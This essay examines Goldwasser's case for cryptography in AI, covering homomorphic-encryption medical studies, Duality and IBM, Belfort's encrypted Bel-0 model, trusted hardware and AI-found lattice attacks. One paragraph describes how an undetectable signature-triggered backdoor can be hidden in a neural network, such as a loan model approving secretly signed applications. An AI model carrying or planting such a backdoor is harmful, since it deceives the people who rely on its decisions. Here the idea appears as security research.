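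Higher degrees also require more successive multiplications, so the noise has to be reduced after every round of training. Because the key is shared, the two key holders can refresh the ciphertext together instead of bootstrapping in the usual way, and only one ciphertext passes between them. A round of training took about 5 seconds, while one ordinary bootstrapping operation would have taken at least 24. A hundred rounds took 500 seconds and matched the unencrypted result to at least six decimal places. On simulated data for about a million patients, with 256 variables each, a round took 187 seconds on a larger server, so a hundred rounds would take a little over five hours.

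These are good results, but Geva and colleagues did not link the records of two real institutions. The Tel Aviv data came from one hospital, and their timings come from an earlier run with a single key. For the linked analysis, they split the kidney cancer data into parts and treated them as belonging to two owners. All the parties were on one local network. The study therefore did not measure how long two hospitals would need to agree on ID numbers, data formats and key holders, which could easily take longer than the computing.

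Like the 2015 protocols, the method protects only against honest-but-curious parties. With more than two institutions, it must either rearrange the encrypted data, which is slow, or rely on the institutions not to collude. The homomorphic encryption should withstand quantum computers, but the matching step would not, so someone who stored the patient codes today might later be able to work out who was in the study.

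Eleven of the 21 authors, including Goldwasser, list Duality as an affiliation. Their licence does not allow them to publish the analysis code, but they offer a compiled version on request for checking the results. Groups outside Duality have built on the idea of shared keys. *A multiparty homomorphic encryption approach to confidential federated Kaplan–Meier survival analysis* (Veeraragavan, Boudko and Nygård, 2026) describes a system for hospitals with different patients. Each hospital counts its deaths and the patients still at risk at each time point, and encrypts only those totals. The server only has to combine the encrypted totals, and a committee of key holders decrypts the sums. Veeraragavan and Nygård work at the Cancer Registry of Norway.

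### Partners, customers and the IBM agreement

Duality Technologies' own publicity is weaker evidence. The company advertises that its software produces genome studies "up to 30x faster" and that researchers at Harvard Medical School and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute have confirmed its abilities. The speed claim is close to the ratio of 193 hours to 5.6, which would fall to about 7 with the later figure for the rival method. Gusev works at both institutions and co-wrote the 2020 study, so the confirmation is not independent if the company means him.

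Duality Technologies' *Duality Wins the iDash Competition for Fastest Computations on Genomic Data* announces the company's win in iDASH, an annual contest in which teams solve the same problem under encryption. Its researchers shared first place in the 2018 task on genome studies. The result is more informative than a company's own benchmark because outside judges compared rival methods on the same task, though the dataset was small.

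The partners named on Duality's website include Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle, Intel, Nvidia, Deloitte, the London Stock Exchange Group and DARPA, the US military's research agency. The list doesn't separate companies that resell the software from those that supply servers or use the software on real data. DARPA has confirmed that in 2021 it chose Duality to lead one of four teams designing hardware to speed up FHE. It started the programme because FHE was too slow on ordinary processors for many uses. This research contract isn't evidence that the US military runs its analyses on Duality's software.

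Duality's advisers include Mike Rogers, who directed the US National Security Agency; Sir Jeremy Fleming, who directed its British counterpart, GCHQ; and two former heads of anti-money-laundering work at large banks. The choice of advisers is better evidence of which customers the company wants than of which it has.

The most recent large partnership is with IBM, which announced it in August 2026. According to *IBM, Duality Partner on Sovereign AI Data Controls* (Jamison, 2026), IBM supplies Sovereign Core, software that lets an organisation keep its encryption keys, access rules and activity logs in its own environment. Duality's technology runs approved analyses and AI programs on protected data without collecting the data in one place. IBM suggests using the combination to run the same program across several departments or clouds, borrow public cloud capacity for sensitive work, and send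 confidential queries to outside data providers.

IBM's announcement is good evidence that the partnership exists and that IBM expects demand from governments, hospitals and banks. Jamison names no customer, gives no running times and does not mention homomorphic encryption. A program that runs separately in each department can keep raw data in place without that encryption. Buyers would have to ask which method protects each step, because a security proof for one method does not apply to another.

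The genome and cancer studies also do not show how fast the AI programs in IBM's plans would run under encryption. They computed fixed statistics that a research team needs once and can wait for. Neural networks need far more successive multiplications. Geva and colleagues cite a system that took about two hours to classify one small image with a 56-layer network, with most of that time spent on bootstrapping. Later systems are faster, but a language model is much larger than that network and has to run again for every word or part of a word it produces.

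## Goldwasser's public case for secure computation in AI, and what has tested it

Goldwasser's public argument covers more than medical and genomic data. In her March 2025 lecture at the University of Oxford, she said that machine learning is shifting power to whoever has the data and the algorithmic expertise, while everyone else comes to rely on models they don't understand or control. She thinks cryptographers can help because their field studies how to use technology safely when you don't trust the people who run it.

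Goldwasser wants machine learning researchers to work the way cryptographers do. Cryptographers first define the task, describe mathematically what an adversary can do, and define what would count as secure. They then build a system and prove that it meets the definition. The proof usually needs an assumption, such as that a problem is hard, that several parties won't all collude, or that a piece of hardware works as promised. She would like to make as few of these assumptions as possible. Sometimes cryptographers prove instead that nothing can meet the definition. She complained that machine learning papers rarely define their goals.

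The adversary in these proofs has limited computing time but can use any strategy. Goldwasser said that machine learning researchers used to object that they weren't designing against an adversary. She replied that AI systems are now valuable targets for states and companies, and that a system that withstands the worst adversary also withstands milder ones.

Her lecture covered privacy, verification and robustness. She considers privacy the easiest of the three to define, though not necessarily the easiest to achieve efficiently. Privacy means that someone who sees the encrypted records should learn no more about them than the finished model reveals. Verification means checking that a model, or a particular answer, is right. For example, if a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6 and also supplies the numbers 3 and −2, anyone can check that 3 · 30 − 2 · 42 = 6.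 Every common divisor of 30 and 42 must divide 6, so none can be larger. Goldwasser and two of her students trained a model to supply such numbers. It gave a valid proof about 60 percent of the time at first, and up to 96 percent with other methods. For a question such as how long a patient will live, nobody has an equally clear definition of a correct answer.

Robustness concerns how a model behaves when its inputs change, by chance or through tampering. Goldwasser described a proof that, if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest company can hide a backdoor in any neural network. A loan model with such a backdoor would approve any application that carries a secret signature. A bank could not find the backdoor just by trying out inputs, and encrypting the applicants' data would not protect against it.

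Goldwasser has made versions of this case for years. In *The Emerging Role of Cryptography in Trustworthy AI* (2020), she proposed using cryptography to protect training data, verify models and trace models that someone has modified. In a 2021 talk with the same title, she replaced tracing with robustness. She kept those three themes in *Trust and Distrust in ML*, her 2025 lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study.

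On 4 December 2026, Goldwasser made the case for secure computation in AI to business readers in *Fortune*. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) opens with a disclosure that she co-founded Duality, which sells homomorphic encryption products, and that the article mentions the company. She has a commercial interest in people taking her advice, so it helps that other experts have written about the same technical questions.

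Goldwasser's own privacy work does not yet meet the standard she sets for the field, which is security against a worst-case adversary. The 2015 protocols and the 2023 cancer study protect only against parties that follow the rules. In the lecture she treated this as a matter of computational overhead, which depends on how badly the adversary may behave, how complex the computation is, and which assumptions the designers accept.

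### A language model on encrypted prompts

Goldwasser said in the lecture that she hates hearing people call homomorphic encryption nice in theory but impractical, because what is impractical usually becomes practical later. That claim is hard to disprove because it has no deadline. She also said that, as of March 2025, homomorphic encryption could handle linear and logistic regression but was obviously not ready for large language models.

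Twenty months later, Belfort, a spin-off of a Belgian university's cryptography lab, announced a public preview of a language model running under encryption (De Poorter, 2026, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*). Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia B200 chips. The user's device encrypts the prompt, the server computes the answer without decrypting anything, and the device decrypts the result. De Poorter, Belfort's chief executive, says Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes.

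The announcement gives two tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives 1.7, or about 0.6 seconds per token. In that time the encrypted data passes through 32 layers, each with its own bootstrapping. The older system that Geva and colleagues cited took about two hours to put one small image through 56 layers. The hardware and networks differ, but the improvement is still very large.

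A 100-token answer takes about a minute, which would be fine for work that runs overnight. The length limit is a bigger problem. Belfort suggests using Bel-0 to summarise or classify documents, but a prompt can have at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and most medical letters are longer. The prompt and answer together can have at most 513 tokens. The server has to keep encrypted intermediate results for every earlier token in the chips' memory, so longer texts need more memory and more work per token.

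The public preview also doesn't give its users any real privacy. They all share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so anyone who intercepts an encrypted prompt can read it. De Poorter's announcement says only the user holds the key, which is not true of the preview, though the announcement does warn people to use only test data. Belfort says testers have run the system with their own keys and that future releases will give each user or organisation a separate one.

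Belfort chose a shared key because each secret key requires about 45 GB of evaluation keys, which the server needs to multiply and bootstrap ciphertexts. If each user had a separate key, a user with a 100-megabit connection would need about an hour for the one-time upload, and the evaluation keys for a thousand users would fill 45 TB. A request with a 100-token answer adds only about 1.4 MB of traffic.

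Bel-0 serves one user at a time. Belfort, a young company making forecasts about its own product, estimates that several users sharing one chip could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about 3.6 cents for a 100-token answer. It plans models with 27 and 70 billion parameters, and says that by 2029 dedicated hardware should make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house.

Like the 2015 protocols, Bel-0 doesn't prove that the server ran the right computation. The operator could substitute a cheaper model and return a properly encrypted answer from it. The operator can also see when a request arrives, its size and the network address it came from.

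Bel-0 also tests only part of what Goldwasser discussed. She had raised the cost of training and fine-tuning large language models on encrypted data, while Belfort ran inference on a model that Meta had already trained in the ordinary way. Training repeats a more complicated computation over an enormous amount of text, and nothing about Bel-0 suggests that training on encrypted data is close.

Software for smaller models is further along. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes a Google tool that converts ordinary programs into ones that work on encrypted data. Kun, who works on the tool, says it can convert trained models and gives four small examples. Bost and colleagues had to assemble the protocol for each kind of classifier by hand, so automatic conversion would remove much of the expert labour. Such a tool may matter more than Bel-0 to a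 hospital that needs a risk score rather than a chatbot.

### The case for trusted hardware, and its weak points

Goldwasser called trusted hardware the big player in private computing. The chip processes the data in a protected area and usually provides attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran. Attestation gives the user some evidence that the operator did not swap the model, and Bel-0 does not provide such evidence.

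Companies are already selling it for language models. *Brave adds end-to-end encryption for Leo AI chats* (Sudhanshu K, 2026) reports that the browser company Brave uses such chips so that it cannot read users' conversations with one of its chatbot's models. Brave combines them with Oblivious HTTP, which relays messages in a way that separates a user's network address from the content. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes a similar service for businesses, still in beta, and says that customers can use the attestation records in audits.

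Goldwasser warned her audience about side channels, which are physical traces of a computation that reveal something about the data. For example, some simple decryption programs go through the key bit by bit, doing one multiplication for a 0 and two for a 1. Someone who measures the chip's power consumption can read the key from the pattern. Data can also leak when two customers use the same chip and something remains from the first customer's work. Engineers know how to prevent many such leaks, but they have to find each one, and the chip is held by the company that runs the data centre, which the user wanted to keep from seeing the data.

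Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that chips with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), do not resolve the conflict between AI features and private messaging. People who use an encrypted messenger expect that only the participants can read a conversation. If an AI feature sends the text to a server, that privacy depends on the chip as well as on the mathematics of encryption.

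Goldwasser sees the two methods as complementary. In the lecture she described a project in which several hospitals trained a shared model on images of tissue samples. The images were too large to send, so each hospital trained the model locally and sent only updates, which trusted hardware protected. In *Fortune* she wrote that "cryptography combined with secure hardware remains our most powerful tool". That position is sensible in 2026, because the hardware can run much larger models than homomorphic encryption can, but it requires the kind of assumption she had said she would like to minimise.

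### Anthropic's lattice algorithms

Slow software can improve, but homomorphic encryption would be useless if someone solved the problem its security depends on. On 30 November 2026, the day Belfort released Bel-0, Anthropic published AI-discovered quantum algorithms for certain lattice problems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithms exploit the extra structure that makes some lattice schemes efficient. Earlier practical attacks had mostly ignored that structure.

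This structure is the one in Ring-LWE. The new algorithms apply when the degree, which is the length of its single list of coefficients, is a power of two and extremely large. They run in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the degree but much more slowly than an exponential.

A made-up example shows why such a result can be important in theory and harmless in practice. Suppose the ordinary attack takes 2^n steps for degree n, and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)^4:

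| Degree n | Ordinary attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^10,000 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^65,536 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^1,048,576 | 2^160,000 |

At a degree of 1,024 the new attack is far slower, and it only becomes faster above 65,536. Even then, no computer could finish it. But if the exponent were 3 instead of 4, the new attack would be faster at a degree of about 1,000. A general statement about growth leaves out such details, so cryptographers have to work out how long the attack would take against each real scheme.

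The evidence so far is reassuring for the main post-quantum standards, which use degrees of 256 to 1,024. Ryan reports that Anthropic's own paper rules out practical attacks on two of them, ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the second of which web browsers, Signal and iMessage use to agree on keys. He advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now, though he thinks experts should reassess the standards' strength. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, also sees no immediate threat but warns against dismissing the breakthrough.

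Goldwasser gives a similar answer in *Fortune*. She writes that an attack on today's deployed systems would need astronomical quantum resources, that the research does not improve attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream schemes, and that schemes based on unstructured lattices are unaffected.

The point about unstructured lattices is correct, but it offers little reassurance to users of homomorphic encryption, which mostly relies on Ring-LWE, which uses structured lattices. Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, reports that Bel-0 uses CKKS, a Ring-LWE scheme for decimals that Geva and colleagues also used. Designers could return to plain LWE, but at a degree of 65,536, one list of 65,536 coefficients would become a table of about 4.3 billion entries, and Bel-0 would probably lose its speed.

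Homomorphic encryption also uses different parameter sizes from the standards. To leave room for the noise to grow, schemes with bootstrapping often use degrees of 32,768 or 65,536 and moduli that are hundreds of bits long or more, while ML-KEM's modulus has 12 bits. Ryan notes that the size of the modulus and of the errors strongly affects whether an attack succeeds. Goldwasser may well be right that an attack would need astronomical resources here too, but the assurances about ML-KEM don't establish that, so homomorphic encryption needs an estimate for its own degrees and moduli.

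The 2015 protocols face an older and clearer threat, because a quantum computer that can factor large numbers would break both of their additively homomorphic schemes.

### When an attack counts as a win

Goldwasser calls LWE a "win-win" because anyone who broke the encryption would also have solved the old lattice problem behind it. Breaking Ring-LWE would bring a smaller benefit, because its security proofs connect it to lattices with the same special structure. An attacker could break it without solving the older, general problem, and Anthropic's algorithms are a step toward such an attack.

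A patient whose genome is in the database would also not see an attack as a win. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* describes "harvest now, decrypt later", in which an adversary stores encrypted data until better technology can open it. Intelligence agencies are widely believed to be doing this already. Unlike a password, a person's DNA can't be changed after it is stolen, and it also reveals information about relatives.

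According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), Goldwasser recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations and being ready to replace them. Combining methods works well for ordinary messages, where two devices can agree on a key by two methods and an attacker has to break both. It's harder with FHE, because the practical schemes are all based on lattices. A hospital could add a second kind of encryption to its ciphertexts in transit, but the server would have to remove that layer before computing on them. Anyone who copied the data from the server would then have to break only the lattice scheme.

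Goldwasser also argues that people should welcome attacks, because they gain confidence in a cryptosystem when it survives them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's researchers had used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was not yet in production use. The main evidence that lattice problems are hard is that experts have long tried and failed to solve them. Two AI-assisted advances in about four months suggest that experts had left a good deal unexplored, at least for lattices with extra structure.

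Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green making an argument similar to Goldwasser's after the HAWK result. Green thinks the timing could hardly be better, because the world is just now choosing replacements for older encryption. He makes an exception in case AI undermines all the hard problems or we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where people can encrypt with a key they already share but public-key encryption is impossible. Homomorphic encryption would also be impossible there. If it existed, someone could publish encryptions of 0 and 1 for others to combine, and those would serve as a public key.

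In her *Fortune* article, Goldwasser also says that AI companies should disclose dangerous findings responsibly when others need time to assess them and fix their systems. Shortly before the article appeared, some of these companies had privately told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography now in use, separate from the lattice work. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged that national security systems immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods, although the authorities saw no immediate and widespread threat. Goldwasser supports this kind of coordination.

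Goldwasser opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through open study and attack, and that other countries and laboratories would make the same discoveries anyway. Her argument is strongest for systems that engineers can still replace, because an early warning gives them time to do so. Early warning helps much less with encrypted medical records that someone has already copied, because a hospital that stops using a weak scheme for new patients still can't re-encrypt those copies.
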